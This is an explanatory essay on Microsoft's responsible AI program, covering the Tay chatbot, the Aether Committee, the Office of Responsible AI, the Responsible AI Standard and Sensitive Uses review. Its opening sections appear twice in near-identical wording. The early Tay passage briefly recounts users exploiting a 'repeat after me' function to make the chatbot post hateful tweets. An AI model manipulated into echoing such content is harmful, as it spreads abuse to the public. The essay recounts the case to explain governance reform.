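# Natasha Crampton's 2021 account of Microsoft's responsible AI program

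## From the Tay chatbot to an office that sets rules, 2016 to 2020

On 19 January 2021 Microsoft published *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*, a blog post by Natasha Crampton, its Chief Responsible AI Officer. She describes how the company turned a short list of principles for artificial intelligence (AI) into committees, internal rules, case reviews, training and software tools. She says almost nothing about where the committees came from, and the program's structure is hard to understand without that history.

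### Tay and the six principles

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit had built the bot to chat with the public and learn from what people wrote, which made it vulnerable. Dale Walker reports in IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* that users found a "repeat after me" function and fed it inflammatory lines about feminism and other contentious subjects. Within days the account was posting hateful tweets. It is still unclear whether engineers built the function in or the bot learned it. Microsoft took Tay offline, and by 25 March Peter Lee, the head of research, had apologised in a blog post. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) quotes him as "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Walker judges that until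 then Microsoft had few internal processes for governing how its teams developed such technology.

Tay's influence on the later program is less certain than the usual account suggests. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021) summarises a study of Microsoft that the Forum wrote with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. It traces the principles and the committees fairly directly to the Tay apology. Crampton has said something similar. In *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum*, the industry analyst Nicholas McQuire reported from Brussels in early 2020 that she called two failures "instrumental" in shaping policy: Tay, and the trouble Microsoft's face recognition had with certain skin tones in 2018.

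Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher and now its Chief Scientific Officer, gives a different reason. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, he recalled going to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, in 2016 because AI systems were about to enter areas where only people had made decisions. Both explanations can be true. But all three accounts date from years after the event, and people tend to simplify stories about public failures that lead to reform when they look back on them.

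Microsoft took about two years to settle its AI principles. Roughly three months after Tay, chief executive Satya Nadella argued in Slate that people and AI could live together well if developers worked within strict safeguards. *Our approach to responsible AI*, a short Microsoft document from 2020, describes a first set of principles from 2016 that evolved into the six in *The Future Computed* (2018), a Microsoft book with a foreword by Smith and Harry Shum, then head of AI and research. The six are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The book treats transparency and accountability as foundations for the other four.

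Some of the book's explanations are fairly concrete. Fairness, for example, means that a system advising on loans or medical treatment should make the same recommendation for people with similar finances or symptoms. Reliability includes behaving safely under attack, and the book warns about people who feed a system malicious data, which is close to what happened to Tay. Accountability falls on the people who design and deploy a system. But the list doesn't specify what an engineer has to test before release, or who at Microsoft may turn down a customer. The book acknowledges that the principles must become part of ongoing operations to have any effect, and Microsoft set up a committee "in part" to do this.

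### The Aether Committee

Aether stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, Horvitz founded the committee with Smith and has chaired it. Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, instead credited Shum and Smith. Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics*, an April 2019 comparison of the two companies, probably explains the difference, since it describes Smith and Shum as the committee's leaders "at the executive level". On that reading, Shum was the executive responsible for the committee, and Horvitz was the researcher who proposed and ran it.

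The sources also disagree about the year the committee was founded. Horvitz says 2016, both on his website and in the interview, and Microsoft gave the same year in its 2020 document. Walker and McQuire both say 2017, as does a later Microsoft web page about its approach. Horvitz was there, which is a good reason to prefer his date. His website may also explain the discrepancy, since it gives 2016 for the founding but calls 2017 the committee's first year. Most likely he and Smith agreed to set it up in 2016 and it began regular work in 2017.

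All its members came from inside the company. *The Future Computed* lists senior leaders from engineering, research, consulting and legal, and Walker adds people from sales and a representative of the Office of the Chief Economist. Below the main committee sat working groups, each with expert co-chairs. Microsoft named six of them in 2020:

- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- intelligibility, meaning whether people can understand why a system recommends what it does
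- reliability and safety
- human-AI interaction
- engineering best practices

Researchers did much of this work. Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research, for example, co-chaired the group on human-AI interaction, according to an overview of the company's responsible AI research by Amershi, Kamar and colleagues. The groups wrote opinions and also planned and built software, some of which Microsoft later released as open source.

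Horvitz's page has the clearest description of how advice reached Microsoft's leaders. The working group on sensitive uses was the first to handle difficult cases, typically a product or a customer's request that could seriously harm people. It then presented the new or hard ones to the main committee, which discussed them and refined the group's view. If a question was still open, Aether took it to the Senior Leadership Team, the executives around Nadella, with a summary of the case and often several options and their trade-offs.

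Horvitz told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018 that "this committee has teeth". As evidence, Boyle (2018) reported in *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics*, Horvitz said that Microsoft had cut off "significant sales" and had written limits into the terms of other deals, such as a ban on using its pattern recognition to recognise faces. CIO Dive updated its own report of the talk after Microsoft supplied a statement, and the updated version refers to *potential* customers. Microsoft therefore seems to have declined new business rather than withdrawn service from existing customers. In the remarks that Boyle quotes, Horvitz named no customer and gave no sum, so outsiders could not check how significant the sales were.

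Aether made recommendations to executives, who made the decisions. Microsoft's current training material still describes the committee as advisory and the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive and novel cases. Horvitz's examples show that executives sometimes took Aether's advice, but not that Aether could have stopped anything by itself.

### From advice to rules

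Walker thought this arrangement had failed, or at least had soon reached its limits. He described Aether as useful for spreading ideas but "solely" a non-binding body, which promoted fairly vague principles and had no power to make or enforce policy. Walker, a reporter, cites nobody at Microsoft for this judgment. The company's people describe the move from Aether to the new office as growth. Crampton told him that her office was "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. According to Horvitz's page, Aether helped to "spawn" the office, which then took over several of its functions and formalised them.

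I find it hard to read the list of what changed hands without siding mostly with Walker.

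## From the Tay chatbot to an office that sets rules, 2016 to 2020

On 19 January 2021 Microsoft published *The building blocks of Microsoft's responsible AI program*, a blog post by the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton. She describes how Microsoft turned a short list of principles for artificial intelligence (AI) into committees, internal rules, case reviews, training and software tools. She says almost nothing about where the committees came from, and without that history it is hard to see why the program is structured this way.

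### Tay and the six principles

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit had built the bot to chat with the public and learn from what people wrote, which left it open to abuse. Dale Walker's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, in IT Pro, reports that users found a "repeat after me" function and fed it inflammatory lines about feminism and other contentious subjects. Within days the account was posting hateful messages. It is still unclear whether engineers built the function in or the bot learned it. Microsoft took Tay offline, and by 25 March Peter Lee, the head of research, had apologised in a blog post. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) quoted him as "deeply sorry for the unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Walker judges that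 until then Microsoft had few internal processes for governing how its teams developed such technology.

Tay's influence on the later program is less certain than the usual account suggests. The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), which summarizes a study the Forum wrote with Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, traces the principles and the committees fairly directly to the Tay apology. Crampton has said something similar. In *Responsible AI Moves Into Focus at Microsoft's Data Science and Law Forum*, the industry analyst Nicholas McQuire reported from Brussels in early 2020 that she called two failures "instrumental" in shaping policy: Tay, and the trouble Microsoft's face recognition had with certain skin tones in 2018.

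Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's Chief Scientific Officer, gives a different reason. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, he recalled going to Brad Smith, the company's president and top lawyer, in 2016 because AI systems were about to enter areas where only people had made decisions. Both explanations can be true. But all of these accounts were given years after the event, and people often simplify stories of public failure and reform in hindsight.

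Microsoft took about two years to settle its principles. About three months after Tay, chief executive Satya Nadella argued in Slate that people and AI could live together well if developers worked within strict safeguards. In a short 2020 document, *Our approach to responsible AI*, Microsoft traces a first set of principles to 2016 and says they evolved into the six in its 2018 book, *The Future Computed*. Smith and Harry Shum, then head of AI and research, wrote the book's foreword. The six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft treats the last two as foundations for the other four.

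Some of the book's explanations are fairly concrete. For example, fairness means that a system advising on loans or medical treatment should make the same recommendation for people with similar finances or symptoms. Reliability includes behaving safely under attack, and Microsoft specifically warns about people who feed a system malicious data, which is close to what happened to Tay. Accountability falls on the people who design and deploy a system. But the principles don't specify what an engineer has to test before release, or who at Microsoft may turn down a customer. The company conceded in the book that the principles had to become part of ongoing operations to have any effect, and it set up a committee to do this "in part".

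### The Aether Committee

Aether stands for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research. According to *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, he and Smith founded the committee and he has chaired it. But Nadella (2018), in *Satya Nadella email to employees*, credited Shum and Smith. Axios' April 2019 article *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* probably explains the difference, since it describes Smith and Shum as the committee's leaders "at the executive level". If so, Shum was an executive responsible for the committee, and Horvitz was the researcher who proposed and ran it.

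The sources also disagree about the year the committee was founded. Horvitz says 2016, on his website and in the interview, and Microsoft gave the same year in its 2020 document. Walker and McQuire give 2017, as does a later Microsoft web page about its approach. Horvitz was there, which is a good reason to prefer his date. His website gives 2016 for the founding but calls 2017 the committee's first year, so most likely he and Smith agreed to set it up in 2016 and it began regular work in 2017.

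The members came from inside the company. In *The Future Computed* they are senior leaders from engineering, research, consulting and legal, and Walker adds people from sales and a representative of the Office of the Chief Economist. Below the main committee sat working groups, each with expert co-chairs. Microsoft named six of them in 2020:

- sensitive uses of AI
- bias and fairness
- intelligibility, meaning whether people can understand why a system recommends what it does
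- reliability and safety
- human-AI interaction
- engineering best practices

Researchers did much of this work. For example, Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research co-chaired the group on human-AI interaction, according to an overview of the company's responsible AI research by Amershi, Kamar and colleagues. The groups also planned and built software, some of which Microsoft later released as open source.

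Horvitz's page has the clearest description of how advice reached Microsoft's top executives, the Senior Leadership Team. The working group on sensitive uses was the first to review difficult cases, typically a product or customer request that could seriously harm people. It presented the new or hard ones to the main committee, which discussed them and refined the group's view. If a question was still open, Aether took it to the Senior Leadership Team with a summary of the case and often several options and their trade-offs.

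Horvitz told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018 that "this committee has teeth". As evidence, Boyle (2018) reported in *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics*, he said that Microsoft had cut off "significant sales" and had written limits into the terms of other deals, such as a ban on using its pattern recognition to recognise faces. CIO Dive updated its report of the talk after Microsoft supplied a statement, and the updated version refers to potential customers, so Microsoft appears to have declined new business rather than withdrawn service from paying customers. In the remarks that Boyle quotes, Horvitz named no customer and gave no sum, so outsiders could not check how significant the sales were.

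Aether made recommendations to Microsoft's executives, who made the decisions. In its training material, Microsoft describes the committee as advisory and the Senior Leadership Team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive and novel cases. Horvitz's examples are good evidence that executives sometimes took the committee's advice, but no evidence that it could have stopped anything by itself.

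### From advice to rules

Walker, a reporter, wrote that Aether was useful for spreading ideas, but that it was a non-binding body that promoted fairly vague principles and could not make or enforce policy, and that its limits soon became clear. He cites nobody at Microsoft for this judgment. Microsoft's own people describe the creation of the new office as growth. Crampton told him that her office was "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether, and according to Horvitz's page, Aether helped to "spawn" the office, which took over several of its functions and formalised them.

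The duties that moved to the Office of Responsible AI mostly support Walker. The office took over the Sensitive Uses review, the case-by-case check on AI that could seriously affect someone's safety, life opportunities or human rights. It became responsible for the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook, which its staff wrote with Aether's experts. It also took charge of the company's dealings with outside policymakers. Most of this work requires someone to set requirements and answer for whether teams meet them, which is hard for a committee that can only advise. Crampton, who had been Aether's chief counsel, also moved to the office. Before joining Microsoft, she specialised in copyright, privacy and internet safety at law firms in Australia and New Zealand, according to ChIPs Network's *Natasha Crampton* profile.

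Sources also disagree about when the office was created. Horvitz says 2019 and Walker says 2018. Horvitz's is the better date, because Walker also writes that Crampton had been running the office since July 2019, and Crampton counts case reviews from that same month in her 2021 post. McQuire writes that Microsoft unveiled the office in January 2020, which fits a team that worked for some months before the company advertised it.

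Microsoft gave the office four functions. Internal policy means setting company-wide rules and deciding who is responsible for what. Enablement means preparing employees, customers and partners to follow responsible practices; McQuire mentions a course for business leaders in Microsoft's AI Business School that drew on the office's experience. Case management means reviewing sensitive uses. Public policy means helping shape laws, norms and standards, for instance in consultations with the European Union, which had just published its first proposals for regulating AI when Crampton spoke in Brussels.

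The last of these fits a little awkwardly with the rest, because the people who write the rules for Microsoft's engineers also help argue the company's case about what the law should require. The office belongs to Microsoft's Corporate, External and Legal Affairs division. Combining the two roles is sensible in that internal rules that ignore coming law would soon need rewriting, but the company also has a commercial interest in what the law says. McQuire, who thought Microsoft was leading the field, conceded that a cynic could see the effort as a way to bring business to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

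Aether kept its advisory role but narrowed its focus to new and unsettled problems. It advised the office and the engineering teams as well as the executives. In 2019, for example, it began a project on media provenance, meaning technical ways to certify where a picture or recording came from and whether anyone has altered it. This led to Project Origin, with the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and the New York Times, and later to an industry standard called Content Credentials. Aether also ran what Horvitz calls Laser studies, in which experts from across the company spent weeks or months on one emerging technology. They examined GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model in two of these studies before the products' general release.

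Most of Microsoft's AI policies were still in a pilot phase when Walker interviewed Crampton in spring 2020. Teams had been trying out the first Standard for nearly five months, and Crampton expected it to be in place across the company in 2021.

### How outsiders saw it

Axios published its comparison just after Google disbanded its outside advisory council on AI, a week after appointing it. The council had drawn strong protests, particularly over the inclusion of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google had also joined Project Maven, a US military AI project, and then agreed to drop the contract when employees objected. Microsoft had gathered opinions first, published its principles in a book, and begun to build ethical checks into its product releases, as it had done earlier with security and privacy. It had also defended its military work against critics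 inside and outside the company. Axios concluded that Microsoft had been more systematic than Google.

Axios credited Microsoft with "political savvy", not with more ethical positions than Google's. It said it was not clear that Google's positions were any more controversial. Google also had an internal committee, but its best-known body was an outside council, while Microsoft's was a committee of employees, which gave the public no appointments to protest against. Other outside boards have also struggled. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) cites Google's council alongside the ethics board of Axon, a company that sells technology to police. Axon's board effectively ended in 2022 after three years. An internal committee avoids that kind of public break-up, but it has no independent members.

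Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, examined Aether in her May 2020 study *Decision Points in AI Governance*, alongside OpenAI's staged release of its GPT-2 language model and the OECD's AI principles. She interviewed leaders at each organisation, including Horvitz. VentureBeat reported that the study contained previously unpublished details of Aether's structure, including that it had seven working groups rather than the six Microsoft had named. Newman found that the committee had helped write internal policy on contracts with the US Department of Defense and helped decide policy on face recognition in a federal prison. She concluded that ethical leadership has to come from the top, but doubted that Aether was necessarily a model for others.

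According to Connor Wright's 2020 summary of the study, *Research summary*, any department could raise a concern through a phone line called Ask AETHER, and the committee wrote reports on these concerns for senior management. Wright puts the committee's membership at about 23, so Axios' figure of more than 100 employees presumably included the working groups.

Wright also dwells on the hardest case, the $10 billion contract Microsoft won in 2019 to rebuild the Defense Department's cloud computing. Microsoft held that its principles did not rule out military work so long as the system was safe, reliable and accountable. Aether never published an objection, but it apparently raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. This could well be the same influence that VentureBeat describes as helping to write contract policy, but it is also possible that the committee only voiced a doubt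 and the deal went ahead anyway. Wright concluded that Aether's true impact was "still to be seen".

Interviews are often the only way for an outsider to learn how an internal committee works. Horvitz is about as good a source as Newman could have found on who sits on Aether and how concerns move up the company, but he is a weaker source on the committee's influence because he co-founded it and chairs it. He can point to cases in which executives took its advice. An outsider would need to compare the committee's recommendations with the decisions that followed to work out how often executives didn't take its advice, or what Microsoft would have done about the prison or the Pentagon without it.

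## What Crampton described in January 2021: structure, rules, training and tools

Crampton wrote her post because customers and others kept asking how Microsoft puts its AI principles into practice. By then many organisations had published such principles, and most of them agreed on things like transparency, fairness and privacy. She argues that the hard work begins only after the principles are published. Because the post is Microsoft's description of itself, it is good evidence of what the company had set up and planned, but much weaker evidence of how well any of it worked.

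### The hub and the spokes

Microsoft organised the program as a hub and spokes, meaning that central bodies set the policy and people placed in each team carry it out. In January 2021 the hub had three parts:

- The Aether Committee, the advisory body from 2016, supplied scientific and engineering expertise through its working groups.
- The Office of Responsible AI set the policies and the governance processes.
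- Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, or RAISE, built systems and tools to help engineering teams follow those processes.

Crampton writes that Microsoft borrowed this model from its work on privacy, security and accessibility, where it had "worked successfully". She gives no evidence of that success, but the model's appeal is easy to see. Like privacy, responsible AI concerns almost every product, and a central office can't attend every design meeting. If each team set its own rules, one product might get a careful review and another none. Microsoft gives a similar reason in *Putting principles into practice*, a guide for other organisations, saying that the model combines central authority with a way to apply policies at scale.

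The comparison has limits because security and privacy teams could already work from established laws and technical standards. In the same guide, Microsoft described law on the ethics of technology as "relatively nascent", so the hub had to decide what the rules should be as well as spread them.

Little is public about how RAISE began. Crampton describes it in one sentence, without a founding date, leader or headcount. A 2020 Microsoft overview names only Aether and the Office of Responsible AI. The guide, which dates from when teams were piloting the first rules, doesn't list RAISE among the central bodies either, but it mentions that some engineering groups had assembled their own teams to help them follow the rules and develop tools. Microsoft later described the 2021 post as presenting an "expanded governance structure". The company most likely set up RAISE during 2020, perhaps to bring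 together some of the work of those engineering teams.

This inference rests only on missing mentions, which are weak evidence. Microsoft's training material also leaves RAISE out, probably because it reuses much of the guide's wording. A timeline Microsoft (2025) showed at a webinar has entries for the founding of Aether and the office in the program's early years but none for RAISE. The group did last for some time, since WinBuzzer (2023), a small technology news site, still listed it among the company's oversight bodies in April 2023.

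The spokes Crampton names are the Responsible AI Champs, employees in engineering and sales teams whom company leaders appointed. They raised awareness of the rules, spotted problems and helped colleagues think through a project's ethical side. According to Microsoft's guide, they did this on top of their full-time jobs. They also advised leaders about possible harms and passed difficult cases up to the central bodies. The company expected every employee to contact a Champ when in doubt. In Emerj's *Lessons from Microsoft’s Responsible AI Journey*, a sponsored interview, Microsoft manager Dean Carignan said that the company had relied on volunteers and champions before it formalised responsible AI roles in 2019. If so, part of the network existed before the office that came to coordinate it.

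Microsoft deliberately made the Champs advisers rather than police. This probably made them more welcome in their teams, but it is in tension with Crampton's statement that the hub empowers the spokes to "drive initiatives and be accountable for them". A Champ who thinks a product isn't ready has to tell the leaders who appointed them, possibly just before launch, and has no power to stop it.

Ali, Smart and Christin (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, give some reason to worry about this. They studied technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development, and found that company policies, daily practices and outcomes often had little to do with one another. The workers struggled to get attention for ethics in organisations focused on product launches, and those who raised problems took great personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.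 The study covers the industry and doesn't show that Microsoft's Champs had this experience. Champs could at least take a case to the Office of Responsible AI, which is more support than a lone objector usually has. But Crampton doesn't report how often they did so, or what happened when they disagreed with a team's leaders.

### The first Standard and its pilot

Microsoft published the first version of the Responsible AI Standard internally in autumn 2019. In the guide, Microsoft describes it as the steps that teams must follow when they develop and deploy AI. A key part followed the Responsible AI Lifecycle, which grouped what a team should consider by stage of development. Microsoft's researchers had found that AI projects go through fairly consistent stages but that developers share no common set of tools, so it made sense to tie new rules to the stages.

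Microsoft then piloted the Standard in phases with 10 engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. Crampton reports that the teams liked the examples of how problems can arise but sometimes struggled with how open-ended the considerations were. They asked for more concrete requirements and criteria, more tools and templates, and a closer fit with the way they already worked. The last request is a little surprising, since Microsoft had arranged much of the Standard around the development process to provide that fit. Evidently, engineers needed to know what would count as an answer, as well as which questions to ask at each stage.

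Just over a year after the first version, Microsoft was showing employees a preview of the second. Crampton describes a structure in which each AI principle leads to specific goals, and each goal to requirements that teams must meet. To help teams implement each requirement, Microsoft planned to supply tools, patterns and practices that it would collect from inside and outside the company and refine over time. The goals were meant to explain the purpose of each requirement and appeal to engineers' "problem-solving instincts".

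She gives no sample requirement, but a hypothetical team building speech recognition can illustrate the difference. An open-ended consideration might ask the team to think about who could suffer from the system's errors. A requirement could oblige the team to measure error rates for particular groups of speakers before release, and an implementation method would be the test data and software for doing so. The requirement lets the team know when it has finished and lets others check.

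The second version responded to the pilot teams' main complaints, but more exact rules are easier to satisfy without much thought, and a team can meet every requirement and still build something harmful. Crampton accepts that no set of rules can be exhaustive, which is why Microsoft kept a separate review for sensitive cases. Exact rules also don't remove the burden on engineers. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), an interview study of people who build products on language models, including Microsoft staff, found that responsible AI has a steep learning curve, can come across as bureaucratic, and is often a secondary priority for practitioners with a heavy workload.

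The rollout also fell behind Crampton's earlier expectation of company-wide use in 2021. When she published the post in January of that year, much of the rulebook she described was still a plan. Microsoft had not finalised the second version, which it issued in 2022, and she called the work on implementation methods a "multi-year effort".

### Training and the Envision AI workshop

More than 145,000 employees took a mandatory course, Introduction to Responsible AI, in 2020. This was probably close to the whole company, since the World Economic Forum gave Microsoft's workforce as "more than 145,000" in early 2021. The course covered the principles, how to report a sensitive use, and the Standard, which only a dozen groups had piloted. High participation is expected in a mandatory course and is weak evidence of what people learned.

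The course probably helped most with the reporting of sensitive uses, because that process depends on ordinary employees noticing that a project might need review. A salesperson who has never heard of the criteria won't know to report a project.

Envision AI, a workshop on how to complete an impact assessment, went deeper. The Standard required these assessments, in which a team sets out whom its system could affect and how. The Office of Responsible AI developed the workshop with the team behind Project Tokyo, a Microsoft project on personal AI agents, and participants worked through real situations that team had faced while designing its technology. They practised thinking systematically about how a technology affects a wide range of people, then applied this to an assessment of their own. Crampton wanted employees to get used to asking very basic questions, such as "Why are we building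 this AI system?" and whether the technology is ready for the job.

Teaching this through cases seems sensible, because the pilot teams had liked the Standard's examples and struggled with its abstractions. But Crampton reports only that the feedback was encouraging. A more useful test would be to compare impact assessments from teams that had and hadn't taken the workshop, to see whether the first group found more problems or changed more designs. Microsoft was already extending the workshop to more teams and to groups outside the company.

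### The "paved road"

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, took effect in 2018. Crampton says Microsoft's experience with it taught the company that a new initiative on this scale needs engineered systems and tools, so that teams build in the important considerations from the start. She doesn't describe the systems Microsoft built for the GDPR, but the reasoning is fairly clear. The law gives people a right to see and delete data about themselves. A company with hundreds of products can't reliably honour that right through training and good intentions; it needs software that finds the data.

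Microsoft planned what it called a "paved road" for responsible AI, a set of tools, patterns and practices that would make it easy for teams to meet the requirements in their everyday work. The idea is that most engineers will follow the rules if doing so is also the easiest way to get their work done. The foundation was AzureML, Microsoft's cloud service for building and running machine learning models, which already included two of the company's open-source tools.

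One of them, Fairlearn, measures whether a model treats groups of people differently and helps developers reduce the difference. Microsoft uses hiring as an example in the guide. A model trained on past decisions about whom to interview can repeat the bias in those decisions, and Fairlearn can produce a version of the model that also meets a condition on how it treats demographic groups. The other tool, InterpretML, helps developers explain why a model behaves as it does, for instance by showing which inputs most affect a prediction.

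The guide illustrates the need for such checks with a loan-risk model that Microsoft trained on data from a large lender, whose loan officers had historically favoured men. An audit found that the model approved only low-risk loans, but all of them were for men. A developer who looked only at the risk of the approved loans could easily have missed the bias. Microsoft dealt with it before the system went into use, but doesn't name the tools it used for the audit.

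Crampton concedes that tools can't do the "deep, human-centered thinking work" that goes into conceiving an AI system. They are meant to handle repeatable tasks so that engineers can spend their creative effort on new problems. The guide is blunter about Fairlearn, saying that tools for fair classification suit only "particular, limited, circumstances". Software also can't determine whether a bank should automate a loan decision at all.

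Another limit, which Crampton doesn't discuss, is that AI ethics toolkits tend to give little guidance on power inside organisations. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) found this when they analysed 27 toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. Fairlearn can show an engineer that a model fails one group more often than another, but it can't help the engineer persuade a manager to postpone the launch. Madaio worked at Microsoft Research, so at least one person at the company was thinking about this problem a year later. Microsoft presumably intended the Champs and the central office to address it, which makes it more important to know how much influence they had.

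Microsoft also had a commercial reason to build on AzureML. Crampton presents giving customers the same tools as an advantage. It no doubt was, but it also made the cloud service more attractive, as McQuire's cynic would point out. The two motives are compatible, and a tool is less likely to lose its funding if paying customers also rely on it.

### What the post leaves out

Crampton says she won't address the debates on face recognition, large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and other sensitive applications. A post about process can reasonably set these aside, and she does mention one face recognition deal that Microsoft turned down. The omission matters more for language models. In an impact assessment, a team has to identify whom a system could affect. A team can do this fairly well for a model that scores loans, but it is much harder for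 a model that can write about any subject for anyone, and Crampton doesn't discuss how the Standard would deal with that.

The post also doesn't show whether Microsoft's products became safer or fairer. Crampton gives figures for employees trained, teams in the pilot, and cases reviewed. Useful measures of results would include how often an impact assessment led a team to change or delay a release, or whether error rates for different groups moved closer together after a team adopted the Standard. She also doesn't explain what happens to a team that ignores a requirement.

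This doesn't mean the program was failing. It was young, its main rules weren't final, and good measures are hard to find. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers across the industry struggle because ethics is difficult to quantify in companies that rely on metrics. But Crampton's plans also consisted only of activities. Microsoft would continue to roll out the Standard, turn research into engineering tools and build a culture of responsible AI, and she set no target for judging whether this had worked.

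### The World Economic Forum's study

Five weeks after the post, the World Economic Forum published a longer account, *Responsible Use of Technology* (2021), the first white paper in a series on how companies bring ethical thinking into technology. Brian Green of the Markkula Center and Daniel Lim of the Forum wrote the Forum's article on four lessons, which was based on the white paper. The white paper covered how Microsoft's culture had changed, which tools and processes the company had created, and how effective these were. It also compared the program with a list of best practices the Markkula Center had published in 2018, and found that Microsoft had implemented or begun to implement most of them.

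Green and Lim draw four lessons. The first is that responsible innovation starts with a change of culture, which they trace to Nadella's "growth mindset", psychologist Carol Dweck's idea about learning from setbacks. The second is that tools make it easier for people to change what they do. Besides Fairlearn and InterpretML, they name Error Analysis, which finds groups of cases where a model's error rate is higher than a benchmark. They also name two exercises that Crampton doesn't mention: Judgment Call, a role-playing game, and Community Jury, which brings in people a product may affect.

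Green and Lim's third lesson adds the most to Crampton's account. They argue that companies create accountability when they judge employees partly by how well they uphold the company's ethical principles. Microsoft began with its Cognition team, which worked on products using computer vision, AI, and virtual and augmented reality. Members agreed with their managers on a responsible AI goal that suited their role, as part of twice-yearly goal setting and performance evaluation. Microsoft was extending this to other teams. If the company took the goals seriously, they could matter more than the training, because they give engineers a personal reason to spend time on the work. But the goals could also be easy to meet, and Green and Lim give no examples of them or of anyone who missed one.

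The last lesson, that responsible products are better products, is the least well supported. Crampton makes the same claim when she writes that some teams feared that being responsible would limit them, but later realised that it had improved the product. Green and Lim point to features such as Custom Neural Voice, which creates synthetic voices and, they say, emphasises transparency. They suggest that without Microsoft's processes such products "might have been designed in a less responsible way". That may be true, but they don't compare them with any product that Microsoft built without the processes. Carignan told Emerj that employees respond well when managers present responsibility as a feature that customers want, like speed or quality, instead of "a compliance hoop". The claim is a good way to motivate employees, but it's not always accurate, because sometimes the responsible choice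 is to delay a product or not to sell it.

The headline of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' 2021 announcement, *Ethics Center, WEF, Microsoft Partner to Model Responsible Tech*, calls Microsoft a partner in the study, although the text below it credits only the other two organisations with the paper. The project aimed to identify areas for improvement, but its main purpose was to collect lessons that other companies could copy, and companies are more likely to give access for that than for an audit. Green and Lim mention no failure at Microsoft after Tay. They also describe the hub and spokes in nearly the same words as Crampton, including the successful record in privacy, security and accessibility. The study is therefore mostly not independent confirmation where the two accounts agree. It is still useful as a description, and Mat Mytka, an outside practitioner interviewed in the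 Markkula Center's *Designing Durable Values*, called it "one of the better case studies in this area".

Academic work from these years mostly covers the industry as a whole. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed practitioners about which company structures help or hinder responsible AI. They themselves worked at Accenture, Spotify and the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group. The study most relevant to Microsoft is de Laat's *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021). De Laat searched the web for evidence that 24 companies had acted on the AI principles they had endorsed. He concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, particularly by developing new open-source software tools, and that it would be wrong to accuse these companies of mere "ethics washing", meaning ethical talk for the sake of appearances.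 Microsoft, with Fairlearn and InterpretML, fits his description of these companies well.

De Laat's verdict is more favourable than one might expect from an outside academic, and it carries more weight than the Forum's because he didn't depend on Microsoft for access. But he relied on a web search, which mainly finds what companies choose to publish. Anyone can download and test Fairlearn, but the impact assessments, the Champs' objections and the second version of the Standard were still internal when Crampton wrote.

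## How Sensitive Uses review worked, and the police face recognition case

Alongside the Standard, Microsoft reviewed difficult uses of AI one at a time through the Sensitive Uses review, which the Office of Responsible AI had taken over from Aether. Outsiders know more about this review than about most of the program because Microsoft has publicly described one case several times, though its accounts differ slightly.

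### The three criteria

Aether's working group on sensitive uses proposed the criteria in 2017. In the wording on Horvitz's page, *Aether Committee*, a product or service is sensitive if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- Causing someone significant physical or psychological injury, as a system that guides treatment in intensive care could.
- Damaging someone's legal position or life opportunities. A tool that ranks job applicants could do this, and so could one that helps officials decide whether a migrant is a minor.
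- Restricting someone's human rights, such as privacy or freedom of movement. Cameras that identify everyone at a demonstration could discourage people from assembling.

Because the definition covers misuse, a team can't avoid review by saying that it only intends a harmless use. Horvitz writes that the definition has been "remarkably stable", which is true of the three broad categories but not of their wording. In its guide for other organisations, Microsoft called the second category "denial of consequential services" and limited it to AI that may directly deny someone a service such as a loan or healthcare. That version leaves out legal status and misuse, so the tool for judging a migrant's age would qualify only if someone saw it as a human rights problem. Horvitz's wording is probably a later refinement.

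### From an employee's report to a decision

A review started with an employee, often a salesperson whose customer wanted something unusual. According to Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, an employee who thought a project met one of the criteria reported it through a central tool, which passed the report to the local Responsible AI Champ. The Champ gathered the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the project team, assessed how the system could affect individuals and society, and searched past cases for guidance.

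If no earlier case offered guidance, or if the Champ needed more expertise, the case went to Aether's working group on sensitive uses. Its experts discussed the risks and recommended ways to reduce them. The hardest cases went on to the full committee and senior leaders. The Champ and the office then advised the team, which might have to change the technology, train its users, or narrow the project. Sometimes they advised the team to drop the project.

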